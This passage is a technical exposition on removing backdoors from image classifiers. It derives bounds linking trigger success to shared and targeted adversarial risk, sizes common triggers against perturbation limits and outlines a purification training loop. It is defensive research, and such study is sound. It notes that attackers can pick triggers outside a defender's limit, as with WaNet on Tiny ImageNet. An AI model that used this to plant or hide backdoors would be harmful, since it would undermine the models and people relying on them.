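They call an altered image a shared adversarial example if both models put it in the same wrong class, as in the first row. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues use a similar split to study what happens when an image made to fool one model is given to another. They found the second model usually made the same mistake as the first, but different mistakes were common enough to matter.

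Let $\mathcal{D}_s$ be the images in $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ on which the trigger worked before purification, so that $h_{bd}(x_\Delta)=t$. If the trigger still works on one of these images after purification, both models predict $t$, which is wrong, so $x_\Delta$ is a shared adversarial example.

The backdoored model classifies $x_\Delta$ as *t*, so $x_\Delta$ can't be an altered image that this model classifies correctly. It could be one that the backdoored and purified models misclassify differently, but then the purified model doesn't predict *t* and the attack has failed.

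Such failures can be common. When Wei and colleagues tested their defence on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, an older network design, the purified model assigned 0.08% of BadNets images to the target label but classified only 32.77% of them correctly.

The argument applies only to images on which the trigger worked in the backdoored model. If the trigger failed on an image, so that $h_{bd}(x_\Delta)\neq t$, further training could accidentally make it work. The purified model would then output *t* on $x_\Delta$ but the backdoored model would not, so $x_\Delta$ would not be a shared adversarial example. For images outside $\mathcal{D}_s$, a safe bound must therefore count every adversarial example, shared or not.

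### Two tighter risks

For an image in $\mathcal{D}_s$ and a change δ, the purified model can answer *t* in two ways, either together with the backdoored model or alone:

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=t] = \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=h_{bd}(x+\delta)=t] + \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=t,\ h_{bd}(x+\delta)\neq t]$$

The second term can't describe the old trigger on these images. Wei and colleagues drop it and get the targeted sub-adversarial risk:

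$$R_{tsub}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\left[\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=h_{bd}(x+\delta)=t] + \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}\setminus\mathcal{D}_s}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=t]\right]$$

The first sum counts the images for which some permitted change makes both models predict *t*. The second counts the images on which the trigger originally failed but some permitted change makes the purified model predict *t*.

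The same step without a target gives the sub-adversarial risk:

$$R_{sub}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\left[\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=h_{bd}(x+\delta)\neq y] + \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}\setminus\mathcal{D}_s}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)\neq y]\right]$$

An image can have several kinds of adversarial example, but it counts only once toward each risk. Dropping the unshared examples therefore removes an image in $\mathcal{D}_s$ from the count only if the image has no shared example. If 80 of 100 images have unshared examples but 70 of those also have shared ones, the risk falls by only 10 percentage points.

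Four facts about a single image prove both chains of inequalities:

1. If the trigger works on the purified model, the image counts towards $R_{tsub}$. The change $x_\Delta - x$ is in *S* and produces *t*. If the image is in $\mathcal{D}_s$, the backdoored model answers *t* as well, so the example is shared.
2. If an image counts towards $R_{tsub}$, some change in *S* makes the purified model answer *t*. The image therefore counts towards $R_{tadv}$.
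3. An image that counts towards $R_{tsub}$ also counts towards $R_{sub}$, because *t* is a wrong class.
4. An image that counts towards $R_{tadv}$ or $R_{sub}$ has some change in *S* that makes the purified model wrong, so it counts towards $R_{adv}$.

Averaging over $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ gives

$$R_{bd} \leq R_{tsub} \leq R_{tadv} \leq R_{adv}$$

$$R_{bd} \leq R_{tsub} \leq R_{sub} \leq R_{adv}$$

Any of these inequalities can be an equality. All five risks are 100% if the trigger still works on every image, and zero if no change in *S* can make the model wrong.

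### An example with ten images

Suppose the defender has ten clean images from outside class *t*, and the trigger worked on all ten in the backdoored model. After some training, the five risks are as follows:

| Risk | An image counts if | Images | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{bd}$ | the trigger still produces *t* | 1–2 | 20% |
| $R_{tsub}$ | a shared example reaches *t* | 1–3 | 30% |
| $R_{tadv}$ | any example reaches *t* | 1–5 | 50% |
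| $R_{sub}$ | a shared example reaches some wrong class | 1–3 and 6–8 | 60% |
| $R_{adv}$ | any change in *S* makes the model wrong | 1–9 | 90% |

On image 3, the trigger no longer works, but another permitted change still makes both models output *t*. On images 4 and 5, some changes make the purified model output *t*, but the backdoored model outputs a different class for the same altered images. Images 6 to 8 have shared examples in other classes, such as "truck". Image 9 has only unshared examples, none of which produce *t*, and image 10 is safe from every change in *S*.

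Knowing the target removes images 6 to 9 from the untargeted risk, while comparing the two models removes images 4, 5 and 9. Doing both leaves images 1 to 3. In this example $R_{tadv}$ is lower than $R_{sub}$, but the order reverses if the two models make different mistakes on images 6 to 8. Those images then have no shared examples, so $R_{sub}$ falls to 30%, while $R_{tadv}$ stays at 50% and $R_{adv}$ at 90%. So neither $R_{tadv}$ nor $R_{sub}$ is always the better bound.

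The targeted sub-adversarial risk can also be lower than the overlap between the other two risks. Suppose image 4 gains a shared example in the class "truck". Image 4 now counts towards $R_{tadv}$, because one change reaches *t*, and towards $R_{sub}$, because another change is shared. It still doesn't count towards $R_{tsub}$, because no single change both reaches *t* and is shared.

In a case like this one, where the trigger originally worked on every image, knowing the target adds nothing to the comparison if *t* is the only wrong answer that changes in *S* can produce from the backdoored model. Every shared example then reaches *t*, so $R_{sub}$ equals $R_{tsub}$. A strong backdoor could bring a model close to this if nearly every large change activated it.

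The smaller bound, $R_{tsub}$, also covers fewer attacks. A new trigger could use whichever changes make the purified model predict *t* on images 1 to 5 and succeed half the time. $R_{tadv}$ allows for this 50% success rate, but it exceeds the 30% bound from $R_{tsub}$, which leaves out examples that only the purified model gets wrong. A defender worried only about the original trigger can use $R_{tsub}$, but one who expects the attacker to study the purified model and try again needs $R_{tadv}$.

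### Why shared examples remain without a backdoor

Image 3 in the example counts towards $R_{tsub}$ even though its trigger no longer works. An image can count even when no trace of the backdoor remains, because models trained without a backdoor also share weaknesses.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves a lower bound on how often a small change will fool a classifier, assuming that a generator produces the images from random inputs. For one change to fool two classifiers at once, the bound falls only by twice the rate at which they disagree on unaltered images. If they disagree on 3% of images, the bound falls by six percentage points. A purified model starts as a copy of the backdoored one and normally still agrees with it on most clean images, so the two will probably share some weaknesses.

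The theorem is about changes that fool both models. A shared adversarial example must also lead both models to the same wrong class. Waseda and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests that many of these changes will meet this condition. But ordinary weaknesses aren't tied to the attacker's class, so many shared examples may lead to other classes. Those examples count towards $R_{sub}$ but not towards $R_{tsub}$. For a defender who already compares the two models, the benefit of knowing the target is being able to ignore these examples.

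Some evidence also suggests that shared examples resemble triggered images more than other adversarial examples do. Wei and colleagues compared the features that a network computed for a BadNets image with those for two adversarial examples, one shared and one unshared. The triggered image's features were 38.75 units from those of the shared example and 80.55 from those of the unshared one. This is a single illustration, so it doesn't show how often the pattern holds.

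### Whether the trigger has to be fixed

In their appendix, Wei and colleagues state both chains for a known target, assuming that the trigger's changes lie in *S* and that the trigger adds the same Δ to every image, so $x_\Delta = x + \Delta$. The proof above doesn't use the second assumption, because it applies to one image at a time and allows a different change for each. The lines just before the propositions in the appendix also rely only on the first assumption.

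The extra assumption probably comes from the preceding part of the appendix, which deals with universal perturbations. These are single changes that an attacker applies to every image. The universal adversarial risk is

$$R_{uadv}(h) = \max_{\delta\in S}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}} \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)\neq y]$$

Here the maximum is outside the sum, so the same δ is applied to every image. Suppose the trigger brightens one of two images and darkens the other, and fools the model on both. If no single change fools the model on both, $R_{bd}$ is 100% but $R_{uadv}$ is at most 50%, so the bound fails. This can't happen with a fixed Δ, because the trigger is then one of the changes the maximum is taken over.

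The difference matters because many real triggers aren't strictly fixed additions. A white BadNets patch raises a black pixel by the full range and leaves a white pixel unchanged. The Blended attack changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its original value, and WaNet's warping moves different content in every image. Taken literally, the second assumption would exclude all three attacks from the targeted propositions. Without it, the propositions cover each attack whenever *S* is large enough to contain its changes.

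If the trigger is fixed, a defender who knows the target can get a tighter bound than $R_{tadv}$ by finding the single change in *S* that sends the largest share of images to *t*. That share is at least $R_{bd}$, because the trigger is one of the changes in *S*, and at most $R_{tadv}$, because $R_{tadv}$ allows a different change for each image.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound without assuming a fixed trigger. They require the change to each image to have a norm of at most ρ. The target for each image is the label that the backdoored model predicts for the triggered version. Their risk counts an image if a change of norm at most ρ can make the purified model predict that label. They also assume that the trigger works on the backdoored model for every image, so the target is always *t* and their risk equals $R_{tadv}$ for this choice of *S*.

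Their proof requires a perfect backdoor, but $R_{bd}\leq R_{tadv}$ holds without one. Suppose the backdoored model correctly classifies one out of ten images with the trigger. If training makes that image the only one on which the trigger works, $R_{bd}$ is 10%. The risk that Zhu and colleagues define excludes the image because the backdoored model classified it correctly, so that risk can be zero. Backdoors are usually slightly imperfect. On CIFAR-10, the seven attacks that Wei and colleagues tested had initial success rates between 89.73% and 99.92%.

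The targeted bound also extends to all-to-all attacks because the argument considers one image at a time. The defender replaces *t* with each image's target $t(y)$ and excludes only images whose target is their true class. The usual rule shifts every class by one, so no images are excluded. The proof is otherwise the same.

Wei and colleagues also extend the untargeted version to attacks with several triggers or several targets for the same image. An image then counts towards the backdoor risk if any of its triggers produces the intended wrong class, but it belongs to $\mathcal{D}_s$ only if all of its triggers worked in the backdoored model. If any trigger failed, $R_{sub}$ counts all adversarial examples for that image, so mixing strong and weak triggers makes the bound looser.

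### Working without the trigger

A defender who knows *t* and has chosen *S* has everything the definition of $R_{tadv}$ requires. $R_{tsub}$ also depends on $\mathcal{D}_s$, the set of images on which the trigger originally worked, and nobody can identify those images without the trigger.

Wei and colleagues deal with this by treating every image outside class *t* as if it belonged to $\mathcal{D}_s$. They work this out for $R_{sub}$, and the same steps apply to a known target. The defender then computes the targeted shared risk:

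$$R_{ts}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=h_{bd}(x+\delta)=t]$$

For images in $\mathcal{D}_s$, this makes no difference. For each of the others, it may leave out an image that $R_{tsub}$ would have counted, so the error is at most the share of images outside $\mathcal{D}_s$. That share is one minus the original attack success rate, $R_{bd}(h_{bd})$, which gives

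$$R_{bd}(h) \;\leq\; R_{ts}(h) + 1 - R_{bd}(h_{bd})$$

Wei and colleagues consider the extra term usually negligible because backdoors tend to work on almost every image. It is 0.08 points for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, but 10.27 for WaNet. When they poisoned 1% of the training data instead of 10%, WaNet's initial success rate was only 12.63%, so the extra term rose to 87.37 points. Their defence still reduced the success rate to 1.23%, but the bound can't explain that result.

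The defender doesn't know the original success rate either, so they can't calculate the size of the correction. $R_{tadv}$ needs no correction, so a defender who suspects the backdoor was weak to begin with may prefer it, even though it can count weaknesses unrelated to the old trigger.

When the target is unknown, the defender can't remove the class-*t* images from the clean set, so Wei and colleagues make a second approximation and average the shared risk over all the clean images. With ten equal classes, if the shared risk is 30% on the nine other classes and the class-*t* images have no shared examples, the average is 27%, which is lower than the quantity it replaces. Dividing by 0.9 restores a valid bound, apart from the earlier correction. With 200 equal classes, the effect is only half a percent of the value. A defender who knows *t* can avoid the problem by leaving out the class-*t*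 images.

### From the measured images to new ones

Every inequality so far compares risks on the same set of images, so none of them limits how often the trigger works on new images. If *S* contains the trigger's changes and $R_{tadv}$ on 1,000 images is exactly 2%, the trigger works on at most 20 of those 1,000.

This matters most when the defender measures the risk on the images used for training. A large network could learn to resist changes to those images while the trigger still worked on others. The measured risk would be close to zero and the bound would hold, but the attack success rate on new images could still be high.

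The defender can allow for this by holding back some clean images, provided they are a random sample of the kind of images that the model will meet. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. If the defender measures a risk $\hat{R}$ on *n* held-back images from outside class *t*, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the true risk is no more than

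$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, the defender has 2,500 clean images. Holding back half of them for measurement leaves about 1,125 from outside class *t*, and the margin at 95% confidence is 3.6 percentage points. If the measured risk on these images is zero, a more exact calculation puts the true risk below about 0.27%. With only 50 clean images, the margin would be about 18 points even if the defender used all of them for measurement.

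These limits also assume that the defender knows the exact risk on the held-back images. A search such as the five steps of PGD that Wei and colleagues use gives only a lower bound on that risk. If the search finds examples reaching *t* on 3% of the images when the true share is 12%, the backdoor risk could be as high as 12%.

Finding few examples is still evidence that the defence is working, particularly on images not used in training. Wei and colleagues measured the shared risk on CIFAR-10 test images during ten epochs of their defence. It fell along with the attack success rate, while the ordinary adversarial risk remained high. They attribute the high adversarial risk to the size of *S*, which they made much larger than usual for adversarial training so that it would contain the triggers.

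## Which perturbations the bound must cover

The targeted risk is an upper limit on the backdoor's success only if the perturbation set *S* contains the change the trigger makes. A defender who has never seen the trigger has to guess how large that change could be. If *S* is too small, the trigger may lie outside it and the bound fails, but if *S* is too large, an attacker can reach the target label from almost any image, so the bound is close to 100% and therefore useless.

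### What a larger set costs

The bound doesn't fail all at once when a trigger is too big for *S* on some images. Let *q* be the share of images in $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ for which the trigger's change lies outside *S*. Every image on which the trigger works either counts towards $R_{tadv}$ or belongs to this share, so

$$R_{bd} \;\leq\; R_{tadv} + q$$

Enlarging *S* can only raise $R_{tadv}$ and lower *q*. The defender can estimate $R_{tadv}$ by attacking the model, but can't calculate *q* without the trigger.

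With a single named target, *S* can be larger before the bound becomes useless. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and *S* allows each to change by up to 0.5. An attacker can then turn any image into uniform mid-grey, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey. The classifier assigns this grey image one class, *c*, so an untargeted attack succeeds on every image from another class. With ten equal classes, $R_{adv}$ on the images outside class *t* is therefore at least 8/9, regardless of training.

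If *c* is a class other than *t*, the targeted risk has no such floor. It can even be zero, provided the model outputs *t* only on pictures that differ from every image of another class by more than 0.5 in at least one value. If *c* is *t*, the targeted risk is 100%. A limit of 1 removes the advantage because any picture can then become any other, so $R_{tadv}$ is 100% for every model that ever outputs *t*.

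Wei and colleagues use a limit of 0.2, which is more than six times the 8/255 common in ordinary adversarial training but still too small for the grey-image argument to apply. The high adversarial risk they measured at 0.2 was untargeted, so it doesn't show how many of those adversarial examples are classified as the target label.

### How large common triggers are

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The BadNets trigger in both main papers is a white patch. On CIFAR-10, it covers 3 × 3 pixels and so replaces 27 of these values. On a mid-grey background, each of the 27 values rises by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Euclidean length of the change is $0.5\sqrt{27}$, or about 2.6. On a black background, each value rises by 1, the largest possible change, and the length is about 5.2.

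The Blended trigger changes each value by at most 0.2, but it affects the whole image, so the total perturbation can have a large $\ell_2$ norm. If the pattern and the image differ by 0.5 everywhere, each of the 3072 values changes by 0.1 and the norm is $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5.

Wei and colleagues limit the change to each value to 0.2, while Zhu and colleagues limit the Euclidean length to 3 on CIFAR-10. The two limits admit different triggers:

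| Trigger on a CIFAR-10 image | Largest change | Euclidean length | Within 0.2 per value | Within length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch on black | 1 | 5.2 | No | No |
| White patch on mid-grey | 0.5 | 2.6 | No | Yes |
| White patch on pale grey (0.8) | 0.2 | 1.0 | Just | Yes |
| Blended, gap of 0.25 everywhere | 0.05 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Blended, gap of 0.5 everywhere | 0.1 | 5.5 | Yes | No |
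| Blended, gap of 1 everywhere | 0.2 | 11.1 | Yes | No |

The Blended trigger always satisfies the per-value limit, but the patch exceeds it on most backgrounds. The patch satisfies the length limit unless the background is fairly dark. The Blended trigger satisfies the length limit only if the root-mean-square gap between picture and pattern is at most 0.27. For two unrelated images with evenly spread pixel values, this gap is about 0.41, which gives a length of 4.5, so the Blended trigger probably exceeds the length limit on most images.

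Tiny ImageNet images are twice as wide and twice as high, and Zhu and colleagues use a 6 × 6 patch on them. All the lengths in the table double, but the limit also doubles, to 6, so the answers stay the same.

These comparisons assume that both limits apply to pixel values from 0 to 1, though neither paper gives a scale alongside its limit. A scale from 0 to 255 is implausible, because a change of 0.2 would be less than one step of brightness. The limits could apply to standardised values, since many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation (roughly 0.25 on CIFAR-10) before passing them to the network. In that case, the limits on the 0 to 1 scale would be about 0.05 per value and 0.75 in length, and neither would allow a white patch on mid-grey.

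### The WaNet failure

Wei and colleagues provide the clearest case of a defence failing on a large trigger. Their method cut the success rate of WaNet, the warping attack, from 89.73% to 1.02% on CIFAR-10, but it failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. They found that the largest change WaNet made to any value in an image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, within their limit of 0.2, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, well outside it. They conclude that defences based on adversarial training may perform worse when the trigger lies beyond the perturbation set.

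The size of the largest change can't be the whole explanation. The white patch used by BadNets changes at least one value by more than 0.348 unless every value it covers is already above about 0.65, yet the same defence cut the attack's success rate on Tiny ImageNet from 100% to 0.53%. The share of the picture that changes may matter more. The patch alters less than 1% of the values, whereas WaNet moves content throughout the picture.

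The defender also had about 25 clean images per class on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10, and trained for 20 epochs instead of 100. The Tiny ImageNet backdoor could be removed, since Neural Cleanse reduced its success rate from 99.49% to 0.23% while lowering accuracy by about three points.

Even if the average change is within the limit, the changes to some images may exceed it. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.172, so some images probably had changes above the limit of 0.2. Those images belong to *q*, and the trigger could work on all of them without violating the bound.

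### Other norms and smaller limits

Wei and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with other perturbation sets, including one that limited the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. The table gives the attack success rates after the defence:

| Limit | Change per value if spread evenly | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per value | 0.2 | 1.53% | 6.14% |
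| 0.1 per value | 0.1 | 0.80% | 6.06% |
| Euclidean length of 5 | 0.09 | 1.11% | 8.31% |
| $L_1$ norm of 300 | 0.10 | 1.29% | 5.83% |

The last three limits allow nearly the same change per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, but they differ greatly in whether they allow a patch. The white patch has an $L_1$ norm of at most 27, so it always fits within the limit of 300. It also fits within the $L_2$ limit of 5 unless the background is almost black, but it rarely fits within a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 per value. Whether the trigger was inside *S* therefore made almost no difference to the result.

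Halving the limit to 0.1 per value hardly changed the success rate of Blended. It should have weakened the defence, because the trigger then fits within the limit only if no value in the picture differs from the pattern by more than 0.5. Over all seven attacks, the average success rate was 2.51% with the larger limit and 2.55% with the smaller one. The smaller limit was clearly worse only against WaNet, whose success rate rose from 1.02% to 3.12% while clean accuracy fell from 91.26% to 86.22%.

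### When a defence works outside its set

If a defence removes a trigger that lies outside *S*, the bound can't be the reason, because that trigger could work on every image even if the targeted risk were exactly zero.

The defence may work because the search finds changes that affect the network much as the trigger does, even though their pixels look different. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, describe supporting work by Mu and colleagues, who attacked a backdoored model without choosing a target. The model assigned most of the resulting adversarial examples to the backdoor's class, and Mu and colleagues traced this to a similarity between the features of the perturbations and those of the trigger. Training against such examples could weaken the shared features and so disable the trigger.

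Resistance to a faint version of a trigger may also give partial protection against the full one. A white patch on mid-grey fits within 0.2 per value if the attacker fades it to 40% of its strength. Suppose the classifier is linear and the target's score is 4 points behind the true class's. If training ensures that the faded patch can't close this gap, the full patch must gain the target less than 10 points on the true class. A full patch that gains 6 points would still succeed. In a neural network, even the 10-point limit may not hold, because doubling a change need not double its effect.

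So a low success rate for a trigger outside *S* is evidence only about that trigger and perhaps similar ones. An attacker who knows the defender's limit can look for a trigger beyond it that the search doesn't imitate, and the theory doesn't rule out that such a trigger exists.

### Training from scratch on poisoned data

Some researchers have used adversarial training to stop a model from learning a backdoor in the first place. The defender trains a new model on the poisoned dataset without knowing which images carry the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger report that Weng, Lee and Wu found in 2020 that adversarial training in this setting made models more robust to adversarial examples but also raised the backdoor's success rate.

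This can happen because triggered images in the training set are labeled *t*. Adversarial training perturbs these images but still trains the model to predict *t*. Small perturbations disrupt many of the subtle features a classifier would otherwise use, but they barely affect a high-contrast patch. The patch therefore becomes one of the most reliable features in the data, and the model learns to depend on it even more.

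A defender who repairs a finished model with clean images avoids this problem, because every label is correct and no step trains the model to classify a triggered image from another class as *t*. But clean images contain no trigger for a perturbation to damage, so the perturbations have to imitate the trigger. When training from scratch, damaging the trigger can be enough.

Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the earlier finding was incomplete because it came mainly from tests with patch triggers and perturbations that limited the change to each pixel value. They trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch against six attacks and varied both the size and the kind of perturbation. In their main BadNets test, the attacker added a 3 × 3 checkerboard only to images already in the target class, so all the labels were correct.

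Stronger adversarial training made this backdoor more successful, up to a limit of 12/255 per value. At 12/255 the trigger worked 100% of the time, and clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. At 16/255 the success rate fell close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which shifts and distorts the picture instead of changing pixel values directly, also brought the success rate close to zero and kept clean accuracy at about 85%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the distortion breaks up the patch, so the model can't learn it as a fixed pattern.

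For the Blended attack, the results were reversed. Training with perturbations limited to just 4/255 per value almost eliminated the backdoor, while spatial training failed even at the largest setting tested. Either kind of perturbation easily stopped WaNet.

Again, the trigger didn't have to fit inside *S*. Gao and colleagues blended the pattern at a weight of 0.1 in this test, so it could change a value by up to 0.1, more than six times the limit of 4/255. The kind of perturbation mattered more than whether *S* contained the trigger.

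The direction of the perturbation mattered too. Training on random perturbations of up to 16/255 gave about the same clean accuracy (87%) as training on adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, but the Blended trigger still worked on 30.96% of images after training on random perturbations and on fewer than 5% after adversarial training.

In Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training at 8/255 similarly suppressed some triggers (Blended and WaNet) but not others (BadNets and the Trojan attack). Even the patch backdoors became easier to suppress when the share of poisoned images was low. Gao and colleagues likewise found that spatial training defended against most versions of BadNets with false labels, but not when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use that share by default in their repair experiments.

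### Combining several kinds of change

A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect can include several kinds in *S*. Gao and colleagues did this by distorting each picture spatially and then adding a change of up to 4/255 per value. They also mixed in some random perturbation to preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this cut the success rate of almost every attack they tried to below 10%, though BadNets still partly worked when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data. Wei and colleagues suggest a similar combination for large triggers in their own setting.

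For the bound, the defender can take the union of two sets, which allows one kind of change or the other but not both at once. An image counts towards the targeted risk of the union if it counts for either set, so

$$R_{tadv}(S_1 \cup S_2) \;\leq\; R_{tadv}(S_1) + R_{tadv}(S_2)$$

Adding a separate set of changes to the bound can admit far fewer changes than raising a single limit until it covers everything the defender expects. To cover a white patch on any background with a limit per value, the defender would need a limit of 1, at which the targeted risk is 100% for any model that ever outputs *t*. The defender could instead add the set of all changes confined to one 3 × 3 square, which covers the patch on every background and leaves 3,045 of the 3,072 values untouched. The defender still has to guess the size of the patch, and searching every position takes more computation.

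### One change for every image

Instead of shrinking *S*, the defender can count only universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image. For a fixed trigger in *S*, Wei and colleagues show that comparing the purified model with the backdoored one tightens the universal bound too:

$$R_{bd} \;\leq\; R_{usub} \;\leq\; R_{uadv} \;\leq\; R_{adv}$$

$R_{usub}$ is the universal version of the sub-adversarial risk, measured using the single perturbation that fools the purified model on the most images. For images on which the trigger originally worked, it counts only cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

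A universal bound can stay informative when *S* is large. Suppose an attacker can make the model label each of ten images as *t*, but the best single change works on only two of them. The targeted risk is 100%, while the targeted universal risk is 20%. A large *S* contains many changes that exploit details specific to one image, and most of these will fail on other images.

Searching for one shared addition assumes that the trigger adds the same change to every image, which isn't strictly true of BadNets or Blended. The defender can instead search for a shared pattern. For Blended, the defender looks for the *k* for which the model assigns the most images of the form $0.8x + 0.2k$ to *t*. The attacker's own pattern is one of the candidates, so the largest share of images assigned to *t* is at least the backdoor risk, even though the pixel changes differ from image to image. This search requires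 knowing how the attacker inserts the pattern, including the weight of 0.2.

Experiments with universal perturbations don't follow the theory closely. Zhu and colleagues tested i-BAU, a defence that trains a backdoored model against such perturbations. On Tiny ImageNet, the WaNet attack still had a success rate of 69.82% after the defence, which fits the theory, since warping changes every image differently. But BadNets stayed at 95.92% and Blended at 95.58%, although their triggers are much closer to a fixed addition. The Input-Aware attack fell to 1.29%, even though it generates a separate trigger for each image.

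Differences between individual backdoored models may explain some of this. When Wei and colleagues tested i-BAU against Input-Aware on the same dataset and type of network, the attack still succeeded 56.12% of the time.

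## The training procedure when the target is given

A defender who knows *t* and has chosen *S* can train the model to lower $R_{tadv}$ directly. The procedure is the same as ordinary adversarial training, except that the defender searches for alterations that make the model output *t* and skips images that already belong to *t*. The defender also needs a loss for the altered images, which can train the model either to classify them correctly or only to avoid outputting *t*.

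### The training loop

The defender starts with a copy of the backdoored model and repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of clean, labelled images and set aside those of class *t*.
2. For each remaining image, use targeted PGD to search *S* for the change δ that gives *t* the highest probability.
3. Compute the usual loss on the whole clean batch, including class *t*, and an outer loss on the altered images.
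4. Update the model's parameters to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.
5. Take the next batch and search again, because the update has altered which perturbations work.

The search leaves out images of class *t*, as $R_{tadv}$ does, but the clean loss must include them. Otherwise, a model that never outputs *t* could have a low training loss while misclassifying every genuine image of *t*.

The outer loss is a smooth substitute for $R_{tadv}$, which the defender can't minimise by gradient descent. $R_{tadv}$ counts images, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

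### Label and sign in the search

Untargeted PGD raises $-\log p_y$, the loss for the true class, while targeted PGD lowers $-\log p_t$, and the two push the logits in different directions. If a model gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "truck", the untargeted loss rises fastest when the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" change in the proportions −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02. The search therefore mostly lowers the "cat" logit and raises the "dog" logit. With "truck" as the target, the targeted loss falls fastest when the proportions are −0.90, −0.08 and +0.98.

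The label and the sign have to change together:

| Label in the loss | Direction of the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True class *y* | Raise the loss | Untargeted attack |
| Target *t* | Lower the loss | Targeted attack |
| True class *y* | Lower the loss | An image that is easier to classify |
| Target *t* | Raise the loss | An image further from *t* |

A programmer who changes only one of the two gets the result in one of the last two rows. This mistake is easy to miss because the altered images are harmless and the outer loss falls quickly, as it would in a successful defence.

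Even a correct search can miss an attack, because the change that gives *t* the highest probability doesn't always make *t* the most probable class. One change might give *t* a probability of 0.45 and another wrong class 0.50, while a second change gives *t* 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The search selects the first, but only the second makes the model output *t*. A loss based on the margin between *t* and the most probable other class would select the second.

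### Three outer losses

The main choices for the outer loss, all computed on the altered image, are a penalty on the target, cross-entropy to the true class, and boosted cross-entropy:

$$L_{pen} = -\log(1-p_t) \qquad L_{CE} = -\log p_y \qquad L_{boost} = -\log p_y - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y} p_k\Big)$$

The boosted cross-entropy loss comes from a 2020 paper by Yisen Wang and colleagues on ordinary adversarial training. The loss's second term lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class.

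The penalty depends only on $p_t$. If $p_t$ is 0.05, the penalty is about 0.05 whether the true class has a probability of 0.90 or 0.01. Cross-entropy depends only on $p_y$, so it doesn't control how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. If $p_y$ is 0.4, the loss is 0.92 both when *t* has the other 0.6, and the attack succeeds, and when six classes have 0.1 each, and the model is right. The boosted loss does distinguish these cases, but it treats *t* like any other wrong class, so it also trains the model against errors that the attacker doesn't want.

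The penalty $-\log(1-p_t)$ fits the search best, because the perturbation that most raises the target's probability $p_t$ also most raises the penalty. With cross-entropy, the worst perturbation is the one that most lowers the true label's probability $p_y$, which may lead to a class other than the target.

To see how the losses act, suppose an altered image has probabilities of 0.2 for the true class, 0.7 for the target and 0.1 for one other class. The gradients of the penalty with respect to the logits are

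$$\frac{\partial L_{pen}}{\partial z_t} = p_t \qquad \frac{\partial L_{pen}}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p_t\,p_k}{1-p_t} \quad (k\neq t)$$

For cross-entropy, the gradient is $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient means that the logit rises. The table also gives the probabilities after a step of size 1 on the logits:

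| | True class | Target | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the penalty | −0.467 | 0.7 | −0.233 |
| Gradient of cross-entropy | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of boosted cross-entropy | −1.267 | 1.4 | −0.133 |
| Probability after a penalty step | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Probability after a cross-entropy step | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Probability after a boosted step | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

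The penalty and cross-entropy lower the target's logit equally, but cross-entropy raises only the true class's logit, while the penalty raises the logits of both non-target classes in proportion to their current probabilities. The boosted loss has the largest effect, partly because it adds two gradients and so takes a larger step.

In this example, the penalty raises the true class more than the other class because the true class starts with a higher probability. If the true class starts at 0.1 and the other class at 0.2, the penalty's gradients for them swap. After two steps, the other class has a probability of 0.54, the target 0.28 and the true class 0.18, so the model no longer outputs *t* but is still wrong. Cross-entropy would have kept raising the true class. Real training updates parameters that all images share, so the logits don't follow these gradients exactly, but the penalty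 still has no term that favours the true class.

The losses also differ in how low they must be to show that an attack failed. A model outputs *t* only if $p_t$ is at least 1/*K*, so with ten classes, a penalty below 0.105 means that the model didn't output *t* on that altered image. With 200 classes, the threshold is 0.005. A model outputs a wrong class only if $p_y$ is at most 0.5, so a cross-entropy below 0.693 means that the answer is correct, however many classes there are.

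### Evidence on where the images go

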